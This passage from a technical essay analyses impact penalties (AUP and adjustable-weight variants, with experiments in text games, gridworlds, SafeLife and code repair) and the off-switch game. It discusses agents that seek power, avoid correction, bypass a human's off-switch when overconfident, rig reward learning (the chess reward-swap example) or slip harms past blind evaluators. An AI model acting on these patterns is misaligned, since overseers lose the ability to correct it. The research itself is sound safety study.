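With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises the weight λ by 0.09 and a safe step lowers it by 0.01. The weight stays level on average if one step in ten has a loss of 1 and the rest are safe.

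Suppose the delivery robot faces a new parcel and a new vase each time, starts at λ = 0, and receives a loss of 1 whenever it breaks a vase. It breaks the first seven vases, which raises λ to 0.63 and makes the detour the better choice. One safe delivery lowers λ to 0.62, so the robot breaks another vase, which raises λ to 0.71. From then on, it breaks a vase on every tenth delivery, and the average loss approaches 10 per cent, as intended.

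But a fixed weight of 1 would have saved every vase and still delivered every parcel. With a target α above zero, the rule keeps lowering λ after safe steps until something goes wrong again. If α were 0, λ would never fall, and the robot would break seven vases and then always take the detour.

An assistant that treated a loss as evidence about the human's reward would also do better here. If the first complaint showed that the human wanted vases intact, and that preference stayed the same, the assistant would never break another vase. With the adjustable weight, the same complaint only makes the robot somewhat more cautious about everything.

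### What the bound guarantees

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first t + 1 steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ(0))/η + 1)/(t + 1).

The proof mostly consists of adding up the changes in λ. Each step changes λ by η × (loss − α), so the average loss equals α plus (λ(t+1) − λ(0))/(η(t + 1)). This extra term can stay large only if λ keeps rising. But once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes the baseline action, so the loss is 0 and λ stops rising. Therefore λ never exceeds λ̄ by more than η, and the extra term shrinks as the number of steps grows.

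The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It still needs several assumptions:

- The baseline action is always available and never causes a loss.
- The system observes every loss exactly and immediately.
- Every other action has a positive penalty, and the numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The starting weight is no higher than λ̄ + η.

For the delivery robot, λ̄ is about 8.9, so the extra term is about 90/(t + 1). The bound on average loss is 99.9 per cent after 100 deliveries, which guarantees almost nothing, but it falls to 19 per cent after 1,000 deliveries and 10.9 per cent after 10,000. The robot does much better than the bound, breaking 17 vases in the first 100 deliveries and 107 in the first 1,000. A larger η shortens the early period but makes the weight swing more widely after each loss.

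Overseers who distinguish harmful actions more clearly from the baseline also lower the penalty weight needed to prevent losses. Overman and Bayati show that the agent avoids every loss once the weight λ reaches B/κ, where B is the largest gain in utility over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty for any harmful action. For the delivery robot, this threshold is 10/4.1, or about 2.4, well below the weight at which it stops delivering. If the overseers hardly distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, κ is small, and the required weight may be high enough that the agent also gives up useful, harmless actions.

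The assumption about observing losses can be relaxed. If reports arrive up to D steps late, the bound rises by only D/(t + 1). Random errors that average out add a term that shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of steps. The error from a consistent bias need not shrink. If a judge regularly overlooks broken vases, the system controls the rate of reported breakages, and the true rate can remain higher. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings the true losses are known only occasionally, or are estimated by a judge that makes mistakes.

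The assumption that the baseline is harmless is just as important. Doing nothing is harmless for the delivery robot, but not for an agent driving a car. If the baseline causes losses, raising λ may not reduce the average loss, and the proof fails.

The rule also sets no lower limit on λ, so a long run of safe steps can make λ negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the baseline. In one experiment, Overman and Bayati prevent this by keeping λ from falling below 0, and the bound still holds with that change.

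### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method in two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players choose between actions that may involve lying, stealing or violence. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each available action for its expected reward and strategic value. Five overseers based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so unavoidable violations didn't count against the agent.

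Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, starting at λ = 0 with η = 0.1. The table gives the average violation rate and reward in each game.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
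| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets in both games, and stricter targets led to higher peak weights. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15 per cent target earned about as much as the agent with no penalty, with far fewer violations. A 5 per cent target reduced the reward by about a quarter. In *Pendragon Rising*, even the loosest target reduced the reward by a fifth, so the amount of reward lost depends heavily on the game.

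The close match doesn't directly test the theorem. At a target of 5 per cent in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, λ peaked at 0.82 on average, which implies that λ̄ was at least about 0.72 in some runs. Over 100 steps, the bound then allows an average loss of at least 13 per cent, and the agent's loss was much lower. The theorem also requires losses of at most 1, but a single action in these games can commit several extra violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations used to calculate both the baseline and the loss, so any violation it consistently missed would not appear in the results.

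### A world with seasons

Overman and Bayati built a gridworld to compare an adjustable penalty weight with ordinary AUP. An agent walks to a goal through cells that contain eight species of wildlife, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and a full seasonal cycle takes 50 steps. Both agents used the same eight auxiliary Q-functions, one for avoiding harm to each species. The ordinary AUP agent kept λ at 0.2, while the other adjusted λ towards a target rate of harming wildlife on 22.5 per cent of steps.

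The two agents harmed wildlife about equally often, on 22.5 per cent of steps with the fixed weight and 22.9 per cent with the adjustable one. The agent with the adjustable weight earned a higher total reward, 70 compared with 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs. In an illustrative winter journey of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed weight once stood still for 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the agent with the adjustable weight visited 36.

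The adjustable weight did less well on the amount of harm. It reduced harm from 88 to 61 on the summer journey but increased it from 19 to 55 on the winter journey, so the total rose slightly, from 107 to 116. Overman and Bayati consider the winter result the right trade-off, since each cell holds fewer animals and the agent earns more by exploring. But their loss was 1 for any step that harmed wildlife, however many animals it harmed, so the rule controlled how often harm occurred but not how large it was.

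This is also why the bound does not cover rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. The largest possible loss is 1, so a single catastrophe in 10,000 steps adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average. The weight rises only after the loss, and by at most η. That adjustment can help the delivery robot protect the next vase if there is a new one each time, but it comes too late if there is only one. Overman and Bayati therefore recommend also checking individual actions for extreme risks.

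## How the choice of auxiliary rewards changes behaviour

So far, the delivery robot has had A as its proxy reward and both A and B as auxiliary rewards. Its behaviour changes a great deal if the designer keeps only one of these auxiliary rewards.

| Auxiliary rewards | Shortcut's penalty | Detour's penalty | Takes the shortcut | Takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | λ below 10 | Never |
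| B only | 7.2 | 0.8 | λ below 0.31 | λ from 0.31 to 10 |
| A and B | 4.1 | 0.9 | λ below 0.625 | λ from 0.625 to 8.9 |

Reward A doesn't depend on the vase, so when A is the only auxiliary reward, breaking the vase adds nothing to the penalty. Both deliveries change the attainable utility for A by 1, so raising λ makes them less attractive by the same amount. The robot breaks the vase whenever λ is below 10 and does nothing when λ is above 10. The penalty can protect the vase only if at least one auxiliary reward depends on the vase.

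One sensitive reward among many may not be enough either. Suppose a share f of the auxiliary rewards behaves like B and the rest behave like A. The average penalty is 1 + 6.2f for the shortcut and 1 − 0.2f for the detour, so the robot switches to the detour when λ reaches 0.3125/f. If f is 10 per cent, it takes the detour when λ is between about 3.1 and 8.2. If f is below about 3.9 per cent, the detour is never the best choice, and the robot goes directly from breaking the vase to doing nothing as λ rises.

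### Random numbers for every state

The 2019 gridworlds used random auxiliary rewards that gave each state a number between 0 and 1 and contained no information about what people want. These rewards can still protect a vase because an irreversible action removes options that could have helped earn many different rewards.

Suppose the robot stays in the room forever and only the vase can change. A random reward assigns one value to the room with the vase intact and another to the room with it broken. While the vase is intact, the robot can get the higher of the two values, because it can still break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can get only the second. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the attainable utility for half of all random rewards and hardly changes it for the rest. The average loss across all random rewards is one sixth per step, or about 42 in total at γ = 0.996.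 A penalty based on a single random reward has a one in two chance of failing to register this loss, but with five random rewards that chance falls to 1 in 32.

In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary rewards for the model-free agent, which used 30 by default, and found that five were enough in the Options environment. They argue that so few would not be enough if attainable utilities for different rewards were unrelated, because a designer would then have to draw an enormous number of rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". As an everyday example, they note that someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, although the two goals seem unrelated.

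However, Options is a tiny world, and a crate stuck in the corner rules out a large share of its possible arrangements. In a larger world, the same kind of loss can almost disappear. Suppose the room also contains ten other objects, each with two possible conditions, for 2,048 possible arrangements in all. Breaking the vase leaves 1,024. The highest of 2,048 random numbers averages 0.9995, and the highest of 1,024 averages 0.9990. Ignoring the time needed to rearrange the room, breaking the vase now reduces the total attainable under a random reward by only about 0.12, instead of 42. Moving one cell can change an attainable utility by up to 1, so ordinary movement could be penalized more than breaking the vase.

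The loss is so small because a random reward function nearly always scores some other arrangement almost as highly. A person who wants a particular vase intact doesn't regard a rearranged bookshelf as a substitute. Random rewards can therefore be a poor guide to human losses in a large world, even though irreversible actions still remove as many options as before.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes another problem with penalties that ignore what people value. Many real environments are chaotic, so even walking across a room eventually changes the weather. If the penalty treats such changes like any others, ordinary actions incur large penalties and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers λ until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. The problem is worse for a more capable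 agent, which can predict more of the small consequences of each action. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the measure has to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane, which requires some notion of value.

### One reward for each state

A designer could instead use a separate auxiliary reward for reaching each state, which is close to relative reachability. In the room with 2,048 arrangements, breaking the vase makes half of them unreachable, so the average loss is about one half, again ignoring travel time. This average stays the same however many other objects the room contains.

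But permanently scratching the floor also makes half of the arrangements unreachable, if the state records whether the floor is scratched. So does injuring a person, if the state records the injury as a single yes-or-no fact. Rewards for single states therefore give a broken vase, a scratched floor and an injured person the same weight. The weight also depends on how the designer describes the world. If the state recorded whether each of ten flowers painted on the vase was intact or faded, breaking the vase would rule out far more than half of the arrangements.

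Armstrong and Levinstein recommended a coarse description of the world partly for this reason. A system that forecasts online sales, for example, shouldn't model every customer separately. Lindner and colleagues accept the advice but point out that chaos can also affect coarse features such as the weather. They add that an advanced system may benefit from changing its description of the world to make better predictions, and the designer would then lose control over which details count.

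### One learned reward in SafeLife

In SafeLife, the much larger game in the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues used one auxiliary reward that a neural network had learned from observations. Assigning a random reward to every state wasn't practical there, because an agent would need an enormous amount of experience to learn how much reward it could obtain when the rewards had no pattern.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent sees a 25 by 25 area of cells. At each step it can move, create or destroy a neighbouring living cell, or do nothing. Cells near the agent can't come to life or die on their own, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by approaching it.

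In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for maintaining grey cells in blue areas. One of these was an easy version, another had more green cells, and the third had devices that produced yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, the agent earned reward for removing red cells. Green cells were the equivalent of the vase, because the task reward ignored them but the researchers wanted the agent to leave them alone. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with those that natural development would have produced. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 points to the score.

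The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images and tries to reconstruct them, learned to summarise each view as a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The autoencoder received no information about which cells mattered. While the agent later trained on the AUP reward, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others:

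- PPO and DQN, two standard reinforcement learning methods, trained on the task reward alone.
- A second AUP agent used a random formula, instead of the autoencoder, to turn each view into a number.
- A change-penalty agent lost reward for cells that differed from the start of the episode.

The researchers tuned the settings only on the easy task. Each task generally had four sets of eight randomly generated levels, with five training runs per set. The table compares the main AUP agent with PPO on the levels used for training.

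| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Grey cells, random yellow cells | 39% | 11% higher |
| Red cells | About 75% | Similar |

AUP did best on the easy task and the task with random yellow cells. On the easy task, it began training on the AUP reward only after 1.1 million steps but overtook PPO by step 2.8 million. DQN eventually earned more reward than either. AUP did worst at protecting green cells in the red-cell task. In the task with more green cells, it earned less reward than PPO and DQN even after an extra million training steps, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps, versus 472 for PPO.

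The change-penalty agent caused fewer side effects than AUP in the red-cell task and the task with more green cells, and about as few in the easy task. It earned less reward than AUP in all three. Nothing in these worlds changes by itself, so a penalty for any change closely matches the hidden side-effect score. In the task where yellow cells appeared at random, the change-penalty agent wandered and usually earned nothing. That task is therefore the best evidence that AUP can do something a simple change penalty can't.

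The AUP agent with the random formula mostly did little better than agents with no penalty. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how this agent did in the task with yellow cells. It says in one place that the agent did extremely poorly, but in another that it matched the main AUP agent's reward and caused 48 per cent fewer side effects than PPO. The paper's discussion also says the agent worked well there, so the first statement may be a mistake.

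### More auxiliary rewards in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues then varied the number of auxiliary rewards on the easy task. Adding rewards nearly stopped the agent from doing the task in SafeLife, although it had reduced side effects without reducing task performance in the 2019 gridworlds.

| Agent | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| AUP, 1 auxiliary reward | 2.19 | 30.9 |
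| AUP, 2 auxiliary rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| AUP, 4 auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| AUP, 8 auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With one auxiliary reward, AUP kept 98 per cent of PPO's reward and caused about half as many side effects, compared with a 72 per cent reduction in the main experiment on the same task. This experiment used different random levels and started λ at 0.01, so the size of the benefit seems to depend on such details. With eight auxiliary rewards, the side-effect score was low, but this doesn't count as a success because the agent earned almost no reward. Raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 had a similar result, reducing the side-effect score to 0.99 but also the reward to 12.1.

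Turner and colleagues were surprised that four and eight auxiliary rewards did so badly. Their description of the experiment suggests that the extra rewards may not have been different goals. When the autoencoder summarises a view as one number, as it did here, that number is the auxiliary reward. Eight such rewards would be eight copies of the same goal, each with a separately trained Q-function. If the Q-functions were exact, the eight penalties would be identical and averaging them would change nothing. The collapse in reward would therefore have to come from errors in the Q-functions or from some detail that the paper doesn't describe. In either case, the result would not be evidence that a wider variety of goals makes AUP worse.

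They also varied the number of training levels. With eight levels, AUP's side-effect score was 2.19 and PPO's was 4.25. When every episode used a new level, the scores were 3.93 and 5.04, so AUP prevented only about a fifth of PPO's side effects. It also earned less reward, 26.1 compared with PPO's 32.1. Summarising each view with 16 numbers instead of one raised AUP's reward to 32.0 and left its side-effect score almost unchanged at 3.95.

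Turner and colleagues suggest that a single learned reward worked because destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for many rewards, and so probably for any one of them. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain how an agent with a penalty could earn more than one without. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect protection for things that a task reward ignores. Alternatively, the learned reward may partly track how many living cells are in view. The game's hidden score is about living cells, so such a reward would be much more relevant than it looks. Turner and colleagues call for better ways to interpret the auxiliary Q-functions, which could help to decide between these explanations.

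Overman and Bayati's later tests in software and text games used language model scores instead of Q-functions, so they don't show whether learned auxiliary Q-functions would work in environments much larger than SafeLife.

### The agent's own reward

A designer could also use the proxy reward itself as the only auxiliary reward. The delivery robot with A as both its proxy and its auxiliary reward breaks the vase at every weight below 10, but supporters of this choice are mainly worried about very capable agents gaining power over people. They expect such an agent to avoid obvious damage while people can still punish it, so they consider it more important to restrict the agent's power.

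The argument for using the agent's own proxy reward as the auxiliary reward begins with a loophole in other choices. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. A capable agent could build a machine that would restrict the agent if it ever started to pursue survival for its own sake. Its attainable utility for survival would then stay the same while it became far better at pursuing its actual goal. If the auxiliary reward is the agent's own proxy reward, the agent can't become better at its goal without becoming better at the auxiliary goal, because they are the same. Penalising those gains should therefore remove the motive to seek power, if the agent wants power only to pursue that reward.

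Critics object that this does nothing about disasters that give the agent no power. An agent that designs viruses in a laboratory might accidentally let one escape and cause a pandemic. Because the accident wouldn't make the agent better at designing viruses, a penalty on gains in ability would apply to reading a biology textbook but not to the accident. The storeroom example shows the same problem on a small scale. At λ = 1, unlocking the storeroom and then delivering is worth 12 − 4.2 = 7.8 to a robot whose only auxiliary reward is A, while the shortcut is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The robot therefore takes the shortcut and breaks the vase instead of using a harmless corridor.

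A more basic objection is that the penalty may block the task itself. Most tasks take several steps, and each useful step makes the agent better placed to earn its reward than if it had waited. Suppose a task takes n steps, pays only at the end, and has a discounted return of V from the start. Each step of progress has a penalty that, discounted back to the start, equals λ(1 − γ)V. The total return after the penalty is

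V × [1 − λn(1 − γ)].

At λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a task of ten steps or more isn't worth starting, however harmless it is. At γ = 0.996, the limit is 250 steps. Below the limit, the agent has no reason to choose a harmless route over an equally long harmful one that has a higher return. This supports the critics' claim that, depending on λ, the agent will either pursue its reward much as before or do nothing.

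Supporters have proposed changes to the formula, such as ignoring the reward of the current step and counting only gains. The final step of a task then has no penalty, but earlier steps still do. In the delivery example, neither delivery has a penalty under these changes, because both end the task and leave nothing further to gain, so the robot breaks the vase at every value of λ.

Supporters reply that the underlying idea is sound even if these formulas aren't. A factory owner can tell a manager to make as many paperclips as possible this month without increasing production capacity, and the manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Critics answer that people understand this instruction only because they already have a rough idea of what counts as capacity. It is unclear whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or find better steel. It is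 even harder to say what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it.

The critics have the stronger case against the formulas proposed so far. Using the agent's own reward closes one loophole, but the penalty can't distinguish ordinary progress from a dangerous gain in power. The penalty might still be useful if nearly every catastrophe required the agent to become much better at its own task, but the escaped virus is a plausible counterexample.

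### Rewards that people might want

The remaining choice is to draw the auxiliary rewards from a prior over what the human might want. In the delivery example, A has weight q and B has weight 1 − q. The shortcut's penalty is then q + 7.2(1 − q) and the detour's is q + 0.8(1 − q). The robot switches to the detour when λ reaches 0.3125/(1 − q), so it is less cautious about the vase when it is more confident that the human cares only about speed.

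AUP always picks the better delivery when λ is about 1.56. At that weight, the shortcut's lead over the detour after the penalty, 2 − 6.4λ(1 − q), matches its lead in expected return, 2 − 10(1 − q). But a designer can find that weight only by working out the expected returns, and could then have the robot maximise them directly. If breaking the vase returned −100 under B, the matching weight would be about 1.03.

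A small sample from the prior can also miss a reward that matters. If B has a probability of 5 per cent and the designer draws 20 auxiliary rewards, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them is B. The penalty would then not account for the vase at all. Using every candidate reward, weighted by its probability, avoids this, but only if the list of candidates includes everything that matters. Lindner and colleagues similarly note that AUP and the future-task bonus still require someone to specify which tasks the agent might want to do later.

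The designer might get some of this information from the world. Lindner and colleagues describe an earlier method that infers what people care about from how they have arranged their surroundings. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have taken care not to break it. Another method queries a human about which features the agent may change and selects the most informative questions to ask. Both methods bring human preferences back into the penalty, which AUP's designers had hoped to avoid.

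Turner and colleagues suggested a less demanding compromise in 2019. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets, and keep the Q-functions from all three jobs as auxiliary rewards for a more ambitious task. They expected the agent to become cautious about anything that affects those jobs, including vases, messes and factory equipment, but they didn't test this. This approach would avoid the dilution problem if most of the earlier jobs depended on things people care about, but it wouldn't protect things that none of those jobs involved.

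### Scores from evaluating models

By 2026, language models could judge proposed actions directly, without learning a Q-function for each auxiliary reward. Overman and Bayati use evaluators of this kind as overseers in place of Q-functions, and the overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

In the delivery example, an evaluator might rate safety from 0 to 10 and give 9 to both waiting and the detour, and 2 to the shortcut. The penalty is then 7 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour whenever λ is above about 0.29. Unlike the penalty based on Q-values, this penalty doesn't count the time saved by delivering now as an impact. An evaluator could also treat a trolley differently from a master key, even if both increased the robot's abilities by the same amount.

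Overman and Bayati tested this approach on 300 software problems from real projects. For each problem, an agent produced three candidate code changes, some of which contained security flaws. Ten evaluators scored each change after seeing a few other files from the project. With no penalty, 55 per cent of the selected changes were flawed and 29 per cent solved the problem. When the system adjusted λ towards a target of 5 per cent flawed changes, it met the target and solved 14.3 per cent of the problems. Always choosing the baseline change would have solved 12 per cent with no flaws, so with the penalty the system kept only a small part of its advantage over the baseline.

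The method came close to its targets with one to ten evaluators, and more evaluators made it more precise. The system raises λ whenever too many flawed changes get through, so coming close to the targets doesn't by itself show that the evaluators recognised the flaws. Better evaluators should mainly let the agent solve more problems at the same rate of flaws.

Overman and Bayati prove that errors in the scores can reduce the penalty for a harmful action by up to twice the total error. If the evaluator's scores in the delivery example could each be wrong by 3 points, the shortcut's penalty might fall from 7 to 1. Ruling out the shortcut would then require a λ of 10 instead of about 1.4. At that weight, an error of 1 point in the detour's score would be enough to stop the robot from delivering.

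These scores also lose some useful properties of attainable utility. With Q-values, an action that the agent can quickly reverse has a small penalty if the discount factor is high. An evaluator may instead rate a harmless action harshly because it looks unusual, or an irreversible one leniently because it looks routine. An accurately learned Q-function also includes later consequences, whereas an evaluator has to foresee them from the information it receives. A series of actions may therefore do serious damage even though each one looks acceptable to the evaluator.

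The absolute difference is also harder to justify when the scores measure safety. AUP penalises gains in ability because they might help an agent avoid correction, but a higher safety rating isn't suspicious in that way. For example, if a vase is near the edge of a table, an evaluator might give waiting a 5 and moving the vase to a secure shelf a 9. Moving the vase then has a penalty of 4, the same as an action rated 1. Overman and Bayati reduce this problem in the text games by using the action with the fewest violations as the baseline, but that requires reliably identifying the safest action before calculating the penalty.

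## The assistant's abilities and the human's power to correct it

In the delayed specification game, an assistant waiting for the human's message should often keep or raise its own abilities. This is safe only because, by assumption, the message arrives whatever the assistant does. The formula therefore gives the assistant no reason to stay where the human can reach it.

Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might prevent correction or travel out of reach. These two dangers have different causes. An agent with a fixed goal has a motive to prevent correction, since a correction would replace that goal. An assistant that tries to serve the human's true reward has no such motive, but it can still travel out of reach and miss a correction if its model assumes that corrections always arrive.

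### A storeroom out of earshot

Suppose the delivery robot's storeroom is out of earshot. Inside, the robot can finish the delivery in two ways, one right under reward A and the other under reward B. The return is 12 if the robot does what the human wants and 0 if it doesn't. As before, the robot can open the door only at this step. If A and B are equally likely, entering the storeroom is worth 12 if the message reaches the robot and 6 if it doesn't, because the robot then has to guess. Waiting outside is worth 8.1.

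A robot that assumes the message always comes values the storeroom at 12 and goes in. It hears nothing, guesses, and earns 6 on average, 2.1 less than by waiting. A robot that models the lost message compares 6 for going in with 8.1 for waiting, and waits. Attainable utility is 12 whether or not the robot is in earshot, because it measures what the robot could earn if it knew the reward. AUP's penalty for going in would also be 3.9 in both cases.

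The game's formula is easy to repair if the designer knows where messages get lost. Let p(s) be the chance that the message arrives when the robot is in state s, and suppose this chance is the same under every reward function, so that silence still tells the robot nothing. The value U(s) of reaching s without having heard anything is then

U(s) = p(s) × V̄(s) + (1 − p(s)) × [R̄(s) + γ × (highest expected U(s′) for any action)].

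If p(s) is 0 in the storeroom and everywhere the robot can go from there, attainable utility has no effect and only the mean reward matters. If some messages get through, the storeroom's value is 6 plus 6 times the chance of hearing one, so at even odds the robot should go in only if that chance is above 35 per cent.

However, a robot that models the lost message won't always stay within the human's reach. If it gives A a probability of 0.8, entering the storeroom is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 8.64, even if the human is silent, so the robot enters. This is the right choice if 0.8 is the right probability. If the odds are really even, entering loses 2.1 on average, and the human can no longer point out the mistake.

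### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that an uncertain assistant would accept correction. In its model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the human, U. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

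A rational human stops the action exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never below 0 and never below the average of U. The gain from waiting over the best alternative is the smaller of two numbers:

- P(U > 0) × (average of U when it is positive), which is the gain over switching off.
- P(U < 0) × (average of −U when U is negative), which is the gain over acting at once.

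The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning proves that free information never has negative expected value, and explains why quasi-option value is never negative.

This works only if the human's decision depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, waiting would be worth a weighted average of 0 and the mean of U, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with a 2015 attempt by Soares and colleagues to add a shutdown term to a given utility function. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

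The incentive can be very small. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is 0.40σ when the mean is 0, 0.083σ when the mean is one standard deviation from 0, and 0.0085σ when it is two. Even a small loss from waiting can outweigh the last of these gains.

Suppose the delivery robot's only choices are to take the shortcut or switch off, and that breaking the vase returns −100 under B. The table gives the values if waiting takes no time. The last column shows how often the human can make the wrong decision, under either reward, before the robot does better by acting immediately.

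| Robot's probability of A | Act at once | Wait for a rational human | Error rate at which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 9.89 | 9.99 | 1% |

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human errors, and a robot that is certain should wait only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Delay also gives the robot less reason to wait. If waiting takes one step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot bypasses even a perfectly rational human once its probability for A is above about 0.99.

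Later work relaxed the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human send a message about their preferences, from which the robot learns the utility function. They prove that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it represents its uncertainty about that function. A robot that relies on a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, fails this condition. Meeting the condition is not sufficient, however. In the table, a robot that gives B a probability of 0.001 is uncertain, but it still bypasses a human who errs 2 per cent of the time.

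### Wrong beliefs about the reward or the human

The robot uses its own beliefs to decide whether to wait, and those beliefs may be what the human needs to correct. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.001 to B, the case where the human wants the vase intact, when the true figure is one in five, and people err 2 per cent of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.89 and waiting 9.79, so it takes the shortcut. The true averages are −12 for acting and 7.44 for waiting, so the robot loses more than 19 points on average by not waiting.

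A robot that left B out of its prior could never recover, because it would treat every press of the switch as a human error. This is the off-switch version of the lasting misalignment that Hadfield-Menell proved for robots with an incomplete model of preferences.

A mistaken model of the human can do similar damage even if the prior is right. If the probability of A is 0.95, a robot that assumes people err 40 per cent of the time values waiting at 3.7, so it acts at once for 4.5. If people really err 1 per cent of the time, waiting would have been worth about 9.4. A robot can also lose by trusting the human too much. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the robot gets 2.25 by waiting, compared with 4.5 by acting at once.

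### Learning processes that the assistant can steer

The off-switch argument also assumes that the human's response reveals a fact that the robot can't change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting to maximise it. If the agent's actions influence what it learns, it may have reason to steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

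They define two properties that would prevent this to different degrees. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some feature of the environment settles the reward function and the agent's actions only help to reveal it. With h for everything the agent has done and observed, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

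In the main example, a child can ask only one parent for career advice and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. Whether the child can steer the process depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
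| Each answer is equally likely, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. The child learns nothing from this, because its choice of whom to ask determined the answer.

In the middle case, asking either parent gives a one in two chance of each career, so the child can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. If the environment settled the right career, trusting the mother would mean it was banking, and trusting the father would mean it was medicine. It can't be both, so the right career depends partly on which parent the child asks.

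Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that an agent can influence a learning process even when it is unriggable. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets a reward of 1 when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses.

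Riggable processes can also make an agent choose an action that lowers its return under every candidate reward function. Suppose the delivery robot adopts the wishes of the first resident it asks. The resident by the door wants the vase intact (B), and one who cares only about speed (A) is a step further away. If the robot asks at the door, it takes the detour and gets a return of 8. Walking on delays the delivery by a step, which would lower the return from 10 to 9 under A and from 8 to 7.2 under B. The robot still walks on, because it would then learn A and get 9, which is more than the 8 it would get under B by asking at the door.

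The delayed specification game avoids these problems by assumption, since the human states only the true reward function and fixes it before play begins. Armstrong and colleagues also offer a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. This removes the assistant's incentive to steer the process but doesn't ensure that the process returns the correct reward, because one that always returned the banker reward would also be uninfluenceable.

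### Incomplete preferences and a rule that comes first

A person may also have no settled preference for the robot to learn. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon extended their analysis to this case in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025). Developers often train language models on choices between two answers. The annotator has to pick one even if the two are incomparable, for example because one is kinder and the other more accurate, and may pick differently on another day. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks irrational to a robot that assumes complete preferences.

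As the off-switch table shows, a robot has less reason to defer to people if it thinks they err more often. An assistant that mistakes indecision for error may therefore bypass a human whose judgement is sound wherever they have a preference. Benavoli and colleagues propose dropping the assumption that preferences are complete, so that "I can't choose between these" counts as information about the person's values.

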